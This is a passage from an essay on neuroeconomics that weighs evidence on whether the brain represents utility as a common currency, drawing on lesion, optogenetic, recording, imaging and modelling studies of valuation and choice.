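The evidence is less decisive than Yu and colleagues suggest, because someone who chose by tossing a coin would easily pass the test. Their proportions would all be 50%, and 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. One patient's proportions for artworks ranged from 53% to 73%, which isn't far from coin-tossing. Most of the proportions listed for individual patients are higher, so the patients did have preferences, but the test can't show how much of their behaviour came from those preferences.

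Circular choices also increased after frontal damage outside the vmPFC. Yu and colleagues counted how often people chose against their own overall ranking when each pair appeared only once. Patients with vmPFC damage did so 9.9% of the time, patients with other frontal damage 9.1%, and healthy people 5.7%. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a 2023 review, describes the effects of vmPFC damage on consistency as small where they appear at all, and notes that these patients still make decisions readily. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) even reported more rational decisions after such damage.

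Yu and colleagues think several regions contribute to valuation and can partly compensate for one another. Their patients had lived with the damage for about ten years on average, so their brains may have had time to adapt. The patients also chose only between items of the same kind, such as two paintings. Levy and Glimcher's imaging work found a scale suitable for comparing food with money only in the vmPFC, so a more demanding test would be to have these patients choose between a chocolate bar and a sum of money, or between a painting and a gamble.

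Damage may also change the values themselves. In *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking*, 12 patients with vmPFC damage and 41 healthy people chose between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later. The patients discounted the later sums more steeply, though imagining personal events at the time of the later payment made both groups more patient. Extra noise would not obviously make people more impatient, so the steeper discounting looks more like a change in how the patients value delay. But Fellows and Farah reported in 2005 that vmPFC damage does not affect discounting.

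Alternatively, choosing may need the vmPFC only when the options are complicated. Pelletier and Fellows (2019), in *A Critical Role for Human Ventromedial Frontal Lobe in Value Comparison*, doubt that the region combines attributes into an overall value in every choice. They find it critical when value depends on how an object's attributes go together, much as a chair and a table might each be attractive but look wrong as a pair. Vaidya and Fellows also link the region to value judgements under complex conditions. On this view, a healthy person could choose between two snacks with little help from the vmPFC, although the signal would still appear in a scan.

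### Silencing the OFC in rats and mice

Optogenetics lets experimenters silence cells for a few seconds and compare the same animal's choices when the cells are active and when they are silenced. They genetically engineer the cells to be sensitive to light, then shine light into the brain through a thin fibre. Experiments in rodents have produced conflicting results.

Geoffrey Schoenbaum's laboratory at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse inactivated the outer, or lateral, part of the OFC in rats that were choosing between different goods, and reported in 2017 that their choices were largely unaffected. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, then inactivated the inner, or medial, part in the same task and found no effect on choices. To check that the light had silenced the cells, the experimenters gave the same rats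 a task known to depend on the medial OFC, in which an animal has to work harder for each successive reward. The inactivation did change the rats' behaviour in that task.

Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), including Padoa-Schioppa, found the opposite in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*. Mice chose between juices in varying amounts, and their choices followed an S-shaped curve like that of monkeys. When the experimenters silenced the lateral orbital area, the exchange rate between the juices changed erratically and the choices became more variable.

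Species differences can't be the whole explanation. Rats and mice are closely related, and *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) reports that economic choice in rats does depend on the OFC's influence on the striatum. Species differences may still matter when comparing rodents with monkeys. Kuwabara and colleagues found the same groups of value cells in mice as in monkeys, but the mouse cells represented the options by their location rather than by the kind of juice.

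The experimenters may also have silenced different tissue. Panayi and Killcross (2018), in *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, showed that damage to either the front or the back of the lateral OFC impaired rats' ability to adjust when a reward lost its value, but only damage to the back impaired their learning when two cues swapped meanings. A light fibre a millimetre or so out of place could therefore produce a different result. The OFC also lies close to areas that process smell, and Kuwabara's mice learned what was on offer from odours, so some of their trouble may have come from a poorer sense of smell rather than a problem with valuation.

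Training offers a more interesting explanation. In *Processing in Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required to Estimate Subjective Preference*, Gardner, Sanchez and colleagues (2020) found that rats needed the lateral OFC while they were first working out their preferences between goods, but not once those preferences were established. They also tested whether the practised rats were relying on habits or memorised responses to particular pairs instead of comparing the options, and concluded that the rats were doing neither.

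This could reconcile the rat results with the monkey results. Ballesta and colleagues used many different pairs of juices across sessions, so their monkeys may have had to work out a new exchange rate each time, and the rats also needed their OFC when they had to do this. This explanation fits the mouse results less well, unless the mice were also still settling their preferences. Researchers could test it in monkeys by offering the same pair of juices for months and checking whether stimulation gradually loses its effect.

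### Values or a map of the task

In 2021, Jingfeng Zhou, Matthew Gardner and Schoenbaum argued for a different account, in which the OFC's main function may be to represent the structure of a task, meaning what situation the animal is in and what is likely to follow from each action. On this account, value is one of several things the brain can derive from this representation, which is why recordings find value signals in the OFC.

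The account fits devaluation experiments well. An animal learns that a light means food is coming, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness. A normal animal is less eager for the food the next time it sees the light, although it has never experienced the light followed by food it dislikes. To do this, it has to connect two separate lessons, that the light predicts this food and that this food is now bad. Panayi and Killcross describe failure at such tasks as a classic effect of OFC damage. An animal that has already experienced the worth of its options doesn't need to make this connection, so the account also explains why practised rats can choose without their OFC.

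The task-structure account's prediction for the monkeys is less clear. Its defenders could hold that the current made the monkeys expect more juice, not value it more. Expecting more juice would shift choices in the same way, so Ballesta and colleagues' results are compatible with either account. The value account did predict those results in advance, but the task-structure account has the advantage of explaining when animals do and don't need the region.

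### What a realist can take from each result

If practised animals can choose without their OFC, the OFC is not necessary for choice, but a realist about utility has to give up only a claim about where the brain represents it. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists the medial prefrontal cortex, the dorsomedial striatum and part of the thalamus as other places that represent subjective value, and interfering with them also influences decisions. But if realists can always attribute the signal to another region, no experiment can refute their theory, so defenders of Glimcher's hard theory need to name in advance every region that carries the signal.

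If silencing a region ruins choice, that doesn't prove the region represents values. It might instead supply attention, memory or a map of the task, and values might be represented elsewhere in the brain or not at all.

The brain can use a signal it doesn't need. A driver may follow a navigation app on a route he could have found without it, and a wrong instruction would still send him the wrong way. The shifts in the monkeys' choices are evidence that their brains use OFC activity in this sense, and the rat results don't contradict that. The shifts also count against strict constructivism, since the experimenters changed the preferences by changing a quantity they had already identified.

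That quantity might still be an amount or a prediction, which other circuits convert into a value. One could test this by offering juice with different probabilities and stimulating the cells during the offer. Suppose the current adds the equivalent of 0.4 drops of grape juice, which the monkey values as much as 1.2 drops of apple juice. If the cells encode the amount of juice, the boost should be worth about 1.2 drops of apple juice when the offer is guaranteed but half as much when it has a 50% chance, because the monkey would get the extra juice only half the time. If they encode the value of the whole offer, including its probability, the boost should be worth 1.2 drops in both cases. In some recordings, OFC activity reflected delay and effort as well as amount, which favours the second prediction, but the 2020 experiments varied only the type and quantity of juice.

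Even if a result favoured value, a realist would still have to explain why the scale changes. The second stimulation experiment worked only because the same 2 impulses per second corresponded to more value when the range of values was wider. Wu and Glimcher's formula has a fixed slope, b, for each group of cells, but in this experiment b changed whenever the experimenters changed the amounts on offer.

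## Experiments on the scale of the signal

In the stimulation experiment, the OFC's scale shifted with the amounts on offer, which could be a serious problem for realists about utility. The unit of utility is arbitrary, but it has to stay the same while a person compares options, and the sizes of differences have to be right as well as their order.

### Relative preference or value

Two experiments on the monkey OFC appear to disagree about whether a good keeps its value when the alternatives change. In one of them, *Relative reward preference in primate orbitofrontal cortex*, Tremblay and Schultz (1999) gave monkeys two rewards in each block of trials. Wolfram Schultz's summary, *OFC reward preference*, describes a cell that fired more for a piece of apple than for cereal, which the monkey liked less. When the alternative was a raisin, which the monkey liked more than apple, the cell fired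 for the raisin and no longer for the apple. The cell seemed to signal only whether the apple was the better of the two rewards. In *Relative reward processing in primate striatum*, Cromwell, Hassani and Schultz found that nearly half of the cells they studied responded differently to a reward depending on the other rewards in the block.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad offered monkeys three juices in pairs, varying the pair from trial to trial. Cells that responded to juice B usually fired at the same rate whether the alternative was A or C, a property called menu invariance. The researchers concluded that these neurons encode "economic value, not relative preference".

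Menu invariance matters to utility because of its link with transitivity. If the value of each juice does not depend on the menu, and a monkey always takes the juice with the higher value, it can't take A over B, B over C, and C over A, since A would have to be worth more than itself. Those choices are possible only if the value of some juice changes with the alternative, for example if A is worth 5 against B but 1 against C. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest that menu invariance may be why people and animals usually choose transitively. They add that economists have designed conditions in which people systematically violate transitivity, so either menu invariance has limits or those choices do not come from these cells.

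The two experiments may be compatible, because Tremblay and Schultz kept the same pair of rewards for a whole block, whereas Padoa-Schioppa and Assad changed the pair from one trial to the next. A cell's response might not depend on the alternative offered on a given trial, yet still adjust over many trials to the range of recent values. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai read the 1999 result this way. They report that some adjustment happens from trial to trial, but that full adjustment seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials.

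This explanation must also assume that the cell moves the bottom of its scale up to the worst reward in the block. Say the cereal is worth 1, the apple 2 and the raisin 3. If a cell only stretched its scale to fit the best reward in the block, the apple would produce the full response in the first block and two thirds of it in the second, so the response would not vanish. *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex* (Conen and Padoa-Schioppa, 2019) notes that earlier studies had not examined additive changes in the cells' responses. It reports that the cells adapted only partially, so a cell's firing rate still carries some information about value on a fixed scale.

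Blocks with only two rewards also can't show whether a cell encodes the size of a preference or only its order, because either kind of cell would fire more for the better reward. An experimenter needs at least three values to see whether the cell's response to the middle one reflects its distance from the other two. The juice experiments used many amounts, and the cells' firing rates rose or fell with value in roughly a straight line.

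### Range adaptation and its correction

In a talk, Padoa-Schioppa (2010) summarised the adjustment, called range adaptation, in a formula:

firing rate = baseline + span × value ÷ range of values

Across 937 responses of offer value cells, the span, which is the difference between a cell's lowest and highest firing rates in a session, did not differ reliably between sessions in which the offer values covered a range of 2 units and sessions in which they covered 10. For example, a cell with a baseline of 5 impulses per second and a span of 20 would fire 25 times a second for an offer worth 2 when the range is 2, but only 9 times when the range is 10. A fixed scale would be impractical, because a person who chooses between ice creams one day and cars the next would need a scale so long that all the ice creams fell at the bottom.

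The same thing seems to happen in people. *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation* reports an experiment in which participants chose between a fixed immediate payment and various delayed ones, whose subjective values covered a narrow range in one condition and a wide range in the other. The results in the vmPFC, the ventral striatum and two other regions were consistent with a signal that rises less steeply with value when the range is wider. This complicates the imaging evidence for a common currency. If the signal adjusts separately to the foods and the sums of money in an experiment, equal activity for a snack and for $4 may mean only that each is near the middle of its own range.

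Adaptation would distort choices if the brain simply compared firing rates. Suppose a monkey values one drop of juice A as much as 2.5 drops of juice B, in a session with up to 2 drops of A and up to 5 of B. One drop of A and 2.5 drops of B are each half the maximum, so the A cells and the B cells both fire at half strength and the monkey is indifferent. If the experimenter then offers up to 10 drops of B, the B cells reach half strength only at 5 drops, and the monkey would demand 5 drops of B for one of A. The experimenter could produce any exchange rate by choosing the ranges.

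In *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017), Aldo Rustichini, Padoa-Schioppa and two colleagues tested this by halving or doubling the range of one juice partway through each of 220 sessions. If the brain compared raw firing rates, the exchange rate between the juices should have changed by a factor of about two. The average ratio between the two parts of a session was 1.006, so some later stage must correct for the adaptation.

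Rustichini and colleagues propose that the brain rescales the connections between the offer value cells and the cells they feed. In the example, when the range of B doubles, a later circuit would give the A cells half as much weight relative to the B cells. One drop of A still makes the A cells fire at half strength, but this now counts as a quarter. Since 2.5 drops of B make the B cells fire at a quarter strength, the monkey is indifferent at the same point as before. The researchers inferred this rescaling from the monkeys' choices and left measuring it directly to future experiments.

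Distorting a signal and then undoing the distortion helps the brain because firing is noisy. If a cell used only a tenth of its span for the offers at hand, its responses to them would differ so little that noise would often hide the differences. Rustichini and colleagues proved, for cells with linear responses, that the monkey earns the most juice when each cell spreads its whole span over the current range. The theory also predicts that choices should be more erratic when ranges are wide. In 164 sessions they were, though the correlations between range and consistency were modest (−0.41 in one monkey and −0.26 in the other). The monkeys took the worse offer 8.7% of the time on average, and the value they lost was about 5% of what they would have lost by choosing at random. In a simulation that made their choices ten times less sensitive to value, this figure rose to 55%.

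The same experiments give some support to the idea that the signal carries the sizes of differences in value. In almost every session, at least one of the two juices came as a single drop whenever both were available. To choose well, the monkey usually only needed to know whether the amount of the other juice exceeded the exchange rate, so an ideal cell would have been silent below that point and fired at full strength above it. The real cells' firing instead stayed roughly linear, which preserves the size of every difference, although the monkey would have earned more juice with a cruder code.

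However, "value" in these experiments means the number of drops multiplied by an exchange rate. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai acknowledge that this assumes each extra drop is worth as much as the last. If a monkey's utility for juice were the square root of the amount, a cell whose firing rate was linear in drops would not be linear in utility. Only choices between gambles can test the assumption, because choices between sure amounts of juice only show how the monkey ranks them, and a ranking of A, B and C doesn't show where B lies between the other two.

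Wu and Glimcher's fixed-slope formula might still hold for the signal that reaches the choice circuit after the rescaling. If so, the quantity that behaves like utility lies at a stage of the process that nobody has yet recorded. Rustichini and colleagues suggest that some biases in human choice could arise when the correction lags behind the adaptation. That might explain why people's bids for snacks shifted only temporarily in Glimcher's bidding experiment.

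### Dividing by the other options

Range adaptation depends on what a chooser has been offered recently, whereas divisive normalisation depends on what else is on offer now. Neuroscientists first described it in the visual system, where a cell's response to a patch of light is weaker when the surroundings are bright. Kenway Louie, Lauren Grattan and Glimcher found a similar pattern in 2011 in the parietal cells that fire before eye movements, whose response to one target fell as the other targets became more valuable. A simple version for value is

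response = 100 × value ÷ (10 + sum of all the values on offer)

Here are the responses to options worth 10 and 20, with and without a third option worth 30.

| On offer | Response to 10 | Response to 20 | Response to 30 | Gap between first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 25 | 50 | | 25 |
| 10, 20 and 30 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 42.9 | 14.3 |

Normalisation multiplies every response in a menu by the same factor, so it preserves the order of the options and the ratios between the gaps. This changes only the unit, which utility theory leaves open, so a noiseless brain would choose as it would without normalisation. But noise doesn't shrink with the responses. If each response varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10, the option worth 20 gets a higher response than the option worth 10 on 96% of trials when they are the only two, and on 84% when the third is present. A more attractive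 third option should therefore make people worse at choosing between the other two, whereas in the simplest random utility models it should not affect how often the better of the two beats the worse.

Louie, Mel Khaw and Glimcher (2013), in *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making*, tested whether normalisation affects choices in monkeys choosing between amounts of juice and in people choosing between snacks. Both species chose the better of two options less reliably when a third option had a higher value. The experimenters concluded that normalisation affects behaviour as well as firing rates.

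Sebastian Gluth and colleagues tried to reproduce the human result in two experiments with preregistered analyses, one a direct replication and the other with eye tracking. They reported the results in *Value-based attention but not divisive normalization influences decisions with multiple alternatives* (2020). The value of the third option affected how much people looked at it, but did not reliably affect how accurately they chose between the other two. Gluth and colleagues favour a model in which valuable options draw attention. Ryan Webb, Glimcher and Louie replied in the same journal with *Divisive normalization does influence decisions with multiple alternatives*, arguing that the new data support normalisation. Gluth and colleagues then published a rejoinder.

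The size of the effect the theory predicts depends heavily on its constants. With 100 in place of 10 in the formula, adding the third option shrinks the gap between the first two by 19% instead of 43%, and an experiment could easily miss the smaller effect. This makes the failed replication less damaging to the theory, but also makes the theory harder to refute. The evidence from parietal cell recordings doesn't depend on the behavioural dispute, because the cells could normalise their responses even if the effect on choice were too small to notice.

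Other recordings suggest that a cell's response can depend on the menu at one moment and not at another. *Transforming absolute value to categorical choice in primate superior colliculus* reports that activity for an item of a given value was higher when the menu had fewer items, as normalisation predicts. But when the analysis separated trials by the monkey's choice as well as by value, the menu affected only the early response after the monkey looked at an item, not activity later in the same fixation. Wu and Glimcher wanted activity in the valuation regions to be independent of the menu, whereas Glimcher later held that it is not. Both views could be right about some cells at some times, but a theory that identifies utility with a firing rate would then have to specify when to measure it.

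### Measuring utility with dopamine

The strongest test of a cardinal scale comes from cells that release dopamine. These cells fire faster when a reward is better than expected and slower when it is worse. In *Dopamine reward prediction error responses reflect marginal utility* (2014), William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz tested whether the size of this response matched von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility, which is measured from choices between gambles.

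The experimenters first measured two monkeys' utility for juice from choices between gambles and certain amounts. Suppose they set the utility of 0.1 ml at 0 and that of 1.2 ml at 1, and a monkey is indifferent between an even gamble on these two amounts and a certain 0.5 ml. Then 0.5 ml has a utility of 0.5. The certain amount that the monkey likes as much as an even gamble between 0.1 ml and 0.5 ml has a utility of 0.25, and further gambles fill in the rest of the curve. The measured curves were S-shaped. The monkeys preferred a gamble to its average amount for certain when the amounts were small, and avoided risk when they were large. The curves also predicted the monkeys' choices about gambles not used to construct them.

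Stauffer and colleagues then compared the utility curves with the responses of dopamine cells. Suppose going from 0.5 to 0.8 ml adds 0.4 to utility and going from 0.9 to 1.2 ml adds only 0.1. A signal of surprise in utility should be about four times as strong for the first unexpected improvement as for the second, although both are 0.3 ml. The dopamine responses were larger where the utility curve was steeper, both for the outcomes of gambles and for juice that arrived unexpectedly when the monkeys had no task.

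This experiment has come closest to meeting the fifth condition, that the numbers have the structure utility requires. The monkeys' choices between gambles determined the shape of the utility curve, and the cells' responses to free juice could have had a different shape. A signal that merely ranked the amounts would have matched the curve only by coincidence.

The result may also explain how a brain could follow expected utility without doing any arithmetic. In the standard model of learning from surprise, an animal that repeatedly plays a gamble equally likely to yield a utility of 0.2 or 0.8 will come to expect about 0.5, the gamble's expected utility. Stauffer and colleagues trained learning models on the recorded responses, and the models came to predict the gambles' expected utilities. So Moscati's objection that nobody notices multiplying utilities by probabilities is much weaker for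 gambles that people have played many times, because the averaging happens through experience. The objection still applies to a gamble that someone reads about for the first time.

The experiment used two monkeys and one kind of reward, which is a narrow basis for a claim about utility in general. It did not show that the cells put juice and other goods on one scale. Dopamine responses also depend on what the animal expected, so they aren't the values of options. A researcher can recover utility from them only by comparing responses made under the same, known expectation. The unit of the signal isn't fixed either, since Rustichini and colleagues list dopamine cells among those whose responses adapt to context.

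### Testing the signal against axioms

Most experiments on value signals assume a particular formula for value and look for activity that fits it. If the fit is poor, the formula may be wrong or the signal may not represent value. The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean avoided this problem by working out conditions that any signal of surprise about reward must meet, whatever the formula. With Glimcher and Robb Rutledge, they applied these conditions to brain scans in *Measuring Beliefs and Rewards* (2010).

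People in the scanner played lotteries in which they could win or lose $5. The simplest signal of surprise is the prize minus the lottery's average payoff. It would have these values for each chance of winning.

| Chance of winning | Signal after a win | Signal after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | | 0 |
| 25% | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| 50% | 5 | −5 |
| 75% | 2.5 | −7.5 |
| 100% | 0 | |

The axioms are conditions this table must meet if the signal measures surprise. If a win produces more activity than a loss in one lottery, it must do so in every lottery where both can happen. If a win produces more activity when the chance of winning is 25% than when it is 75%, a loss must too, because both comparisons reflect how much the person expected. When the outcome is certain, activity must be the same whatever the prize, since nothing surprising has happened. A signal that tracked only how good the prize was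 would fail this last condition.

Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum that receives a great deal of dopamine, satisfied all of the conditions. In a companion paper, the same four researchers found that activity in the anterior insula violated them, so a brain region can fail the conditions. However, the researchers measured blood oxygenation, not dopamine itself, and other inputs to the nucleus accumbens could affect blood oxygenation there.

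The axioms play the same role for surprise as von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms play for preference. They show that the activity can be described as the difference between a reward and an expectation, where the "reward" is whatever quantity makes the description work. That quantity need not equal the utility that explains the person's choices. The axioms also concern only order, so the signal would still satisfy them if every number in the table were replaced with its cube root, even though the sizes of the differences would change. The scanning experiment therefore supports the claim that the region carries a signal of surprise, but the monkey experiment is needed for the claim that the signal is measured in units of utility.

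### Do context effects rule out a common currency?

Choices change with the context, as might be expected if the brain's value signals do. Kable describes a wide range of opinion about what this implies. Some researchers think the brain may not maximise value at all, and others regard the changes as a predictable result of neural efficiency.

*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* is among the most thorough statements of the sceptical view. Walasek and Brown argue that a common currency would fix the rate at which a person trades one attribute for another. If a little more conscientiousness makes up for a little less charm in a job applicant, it should do so whoever else has applied. Yet adding or removing an option often changes people's preferences between the others, which is known as a context effect. Walasek and Brown conclude that people have no universal scale of value.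 They don't claim to have proved this, since it is hard to prove that something doesn't exist, but they think the absence of such a scale makes context effects much less puzzling.

According to Walasek and Brown, people compare options with respect to a "covering value", which depends on the purpose of the choice. Suppose a university is choosing between two academics. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, and the other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The first is better as a researcher and the second as a teacher. If the university wants both research and teaching, Walasek and Brown think there is no fact about whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. A committee that picks the first candidate one day and the second the next may be choosing for a different purpose each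 time.

If nobody can trade a gap in research against a gap in teaching, the size of either gap is useless to know, and a ranking on each is enough. Walasek and Brown show that choosing by rank alone leads to contradictions. One of their examples compares three apartments as follows.

| | Location | Rent | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | best | worst | middle |
| Apartment 2 | middle | best | worst |
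| Apartment 3 | worst | middle | best |

Apartment 1 beats apartment 2 on location and size, apartment 2 beats apartment 3 on location and rent, and apartment 3 beats apartment 1 on rent and size. Someone who prefers whichever apartment wins on more attributes will therefore prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. In a longer example with seven attributes, apartment 1 has the best average rank, but when apartment 2 is no longer available, apartment 3 beats apartment 1 on four of the seven. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a general result of this kind about combining voters' preferences, and Walasek and Brown apply it to the attributes of a single option.

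The argument explains context effects well, but it may predict too many of them. Yu and colleagues found few systematic violations of transitivity even in people with damage to the vmPFC. Walasek and Brown suggest that such inconsistencies may be rare in everyday life because the relevant covering value is usually clear. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that incommensurable values pervade everyday choice and their observation that people often must satisfy several covering values at once.

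Sripada replies that the argument refutes only a currency that a theorist constructs from consistent preferences, not a scale inside the chooser. His example of the three job candidates relies on decision field theory, in which each option has a running total that grows as the chooser's attention moves between attributes. Adding a candidate changes how the gains are divided among the options, so preferences can shift even though the chooser's values have not.

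Decision field theory assumes that an advantage in personality and an advantage in work ethic can be added into a running total, which Walasek and Brown deny. Sripada's evidence is that models of this kind predict both people's choices and how long they take to choose. That counts in the models' favour, but a model can predict well without describing the process correctly, as Friedman argued with his example of the billiards player.

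Walasek and Brown propose a thought experiment in which people choosing between two smartphones are told to care most about battery life, and they expect the familiar context effects to disappear. But decision field theory would predict much the same, because attention would stay on one attribute. A better test would give people two goals and change the size of an advantage without changing the ranking. If the second academic's teaching score rises from 7 to 10 and committees that had preferred the first candidate switch, they must have used the size of the gap, since the ranking on teaching did not change. The macaques that gave up juice to look at pictures of other macaques already suggest that size matters, because they traded different amounts of one good for a very different one.

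Walasek and Brown also exclude gambles from their sceptical argument as unrepresentative of everyday choices, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility is about gambles. The sceptical argument therefore doesn't apply to the dopamine result, which involved gambles for a single drink. That result doesn't refute the argument either, because the monkeys never had to weigh one kind of good against another.

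### Theories with normalisation built in

Glimcher has responded to context effects by changing the theory of choice. In *Choice-theoretic foundations of the divisive normalization model*, Kai Steverson, Adam Brandenburger and Glimcher (2019) proved that a person's choices fit a model with normalisation if and only if they satisfy certain conditions. They also showed that the same choices result from balancing the value of the chosen option against a penalty for making choices less random. The first result is a representation theorem for normalised choice, and it has the same limitation as other representation theorems, because someone can meet the conditions without having neurons that divide.

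Glimcher and Agnieszka Tymula (2023) extended the idea to gambles in *Expected subjective value theory*. The subjective value of a payoff x is

x^α ÷ (x^α + M^α)

where M is the payoff the person has come to expect and α is a number that describes her disposition. If α is 2, the curve is S-shaped like those of Stauffer's monkeys, steepest in the region a little below M and flat far above it. The person chooses the gamble with the highest average subjective value.

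Suppose she can have a certain $20 or an even chance of $10 or $30. If she expects about $10, the subjective values of $20, $10 and $30 are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. The gamble averages 0.7, so she takes the certain $20. If she has become used to payoffs of about $40, the values are 0.2, 0.06 and 0.36. The gamble now averages 0.21, so she takes the gamble. While M stays the same, her choices obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and a theorist could construct a utility function from them. When M changes, the function's shape changes, as well as its unit and zero point. To predict whether she would gamble on Friday, someone who knew everything about her neurons on Monday would still need to know what she had earned in between.

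## Choice without computed values

In Glimcher and Tymula's theory, the value of a payoff depends on what a person has come to expect, but the person still chooses by computing and comparing values. Hayden and Niv argue that the brain does not by default compute economic values and use them to choose, either in the orbitofrontal cortex or, in the words of their title, "anywhere else in the brain".

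Hayden and Niv use "value" to mean a cardinal quantity in a common currency that belongs to the item itself, not to its comparison with the other options. They accept that the brain can probably compute such values when it needs them. But they claim that it usually chooses in other ways, so experimenters need to show that a task involves valuation before looking for the neural basis of valuation.

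Hayden and Niv argue that valuation is difficult and often unnecessary. Someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need to compute the value of either, because she will take the orange if she is very thirsty and the car if she has to get somewhere. If two options meet her needs about equally well, she can pick at random or repeat an earlier choice. Shoppers who try to work out which brand of tuna is the better buy can spend time worth far more than the money they save. Hayden and Niv take this as a sign that people are bad at comparing time with money, which would be odd if the brain routinely valued both on a single scale.

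These examples are weak evidence. A brain that computed values would also choose quickly between an orange and a car, because even very rough values would be far enough apart. The shopper may have a common scale and fail to apply it to the time she spends deciding. The stronger argument is that several known processes produce orderly choices without giving each option a value.

### Rules of thumb

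A heuristic is a simple rule that ignores some of the available information. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed one for choosing between gambles. When neither gamble can lose money and each has at most two outcomes, the rule has three steps:

1. Compare the smallest amount each gamble can pay. If these differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
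2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the minimum. If these differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize.

Under the heuristic, someone choosing between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000 first compares the minimum amounts, 3,000 and 0. A tenth of the largest prize is 400, which the heuristic rounds to 500 because people tend to think in round numbers. The minimums differ by 3,000, much more than 500, so the chooser takes the sure 3,000 without using the 80% chance. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of people chose the sure 3,000.

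Kahneman and Tversky also offered a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, which divides both chances of winning by four. Both minimums are now 0, and the chances of getting nothing, 75% and 80%, are too close to decide the choice. The choice therefore depends on the larger prize, and 65% of people took the gamble that offered it. As with Allais's lotteries, no utility function fits both majority choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 3,000 has more than 0.8 times the utility of 4,000, and the second implies that it has less.

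Someone who follows the priority heuristic never multiplies a prize by its probability or assigns a gamble a single number. The heuristic also predicts that, for one set of gambles, people will prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but E to A. This cycle could not occur if people chose by giving each gamble a fixed value.

Brandstätter and colleagues limit the heuristic to difficult choices, excluding those where one gamble is better in every respect or the average payoffs are strikingly different. The chooser must therefore be able to notice that a choice is easy, which seems to require at least a rough idea of what the gambles are worth. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (2013) suggests that this rough idea may itself come from simple rules, such as ignoring the probabilities. It cites a study in which people who explained their choices between gambles rarely described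 calculating an average, and instead made remarks such as "$900 is a lot more than $125".

The heuristic also depends on amounts and probabilities stated by the experimenter. It is less clear what would count as a tenth of the largest prize for a monkey choosing between juice and a picture. Even for money, the heuristic's terms had no formal definition for gambles that mix gains with losses until *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* (2025) proposed one.

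In *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models*, Piantadosi and Hayden (2015) considered a chooser who finds the attribute on which two options differ most and takes the option that is better on it. Under many conditions, this person would choose much as someone who computed utilities would. Orderly choices are therefore poor evidence that people compute utilities, and by the same reasoning, choices that fit a heuristic are poor evidence that people follow it. Moscati makes this point when he calls heuristic models "as if" models too.

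Hayden and Niv also cite studies in which people could choose which pieces of information to uncover. People preferred to compare all the options on one attribute at a time rather than learn everything about one option before moving to the next. This is evidence against the view that people finish valuing one option before starting on another, but not against decision field theory, in which attention also moves between attributes.

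### Decision by sampling

In 2006, Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed that people judge an amount by comparing it with a few others they remember or see around them and counting how many it exceeds. If the other amounts are $5, $10, $15, $30 and $100, then $20 exceeds three and $40 exceeds four, so $40 seems a little better. If they are $25, $30, $35, $100 and $200, then $20 exceeds none and $40 exceeds three, so $40 seems much better.

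The theory of decision by sampling can reproduce the curve that economists draw for the utility of money. People come across small sums more often than large ones, so raising an offer from $10 to $20 moves it past more remembered sums than raising it from $510 to $520. The extra $10 therefore counts for less when added to the larger sum, even though, in this theory, the person has no utility curve in her head.

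Sripada agrees that this would not be a common currency, because each comparison gives only an order. The count of comparisons an offer wins is harder to classify. If a cell fired in proportion to the share won, its rate would rise with preference and adjust to the amounts the subject had recently seen, so an experimenter could easily take it for a value cell with range adaptation. A realist about utility might accept the count as a value that the brain computes on the spot. By Hayden and Niv's definition it isn't one, because it depends on which amounts happen to come to mind and not only on the offer.

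### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

In the standard model of learning from surprise, an animal estimates what each option is worth. It could instead learn a policy, which is a set of tendencies to take particular actions. Hayden and Niv's main example is the actor-critic model. For each situation, the critic keeps one estimate of the reward the animal can expect, given how it usually behaves. The actor keeps a weight for each action, which determines how likely the animal is to take it. After every action, the critic subtracts its estimate from the reward received to get the surprise. A positive surprise raises the weight of the action just taken, and a negative surprise lowers it.

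In Hayden and Niv's example, four actions give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. If the animal first tries them all equally often, the critic's prediction approaches 2.25 drops. The surprises are then −1.25, −0.25, +0.75 and +0.75, so the animal takes the last two actions more often. The expected reward then rises towards 3 drops and the surprises shrink towards zero. If the animal happens to take the third action more often early on, that action's weight grows faster, and the animal takes it more often still. The weights may end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0, so that the animal takes the third action every time. Always taking the third action earns the most juice possible, and always taking the fourth would earn the same amount.

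The number of drops each action gives can't be recovered from these weights. The fourth action has the same weight as the first, although it gives three times as much juice. Four actions that gave 2, 0, 3 and 1 drops could produce the same weights, so even the ranking can't be recovered. Hayden and Niv add that partway through learning the weights might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2, which don't match the drops either. The critic's number ends up close to 3, but it describes the situation and not any one action.

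### Why such a brain would seem to contain values

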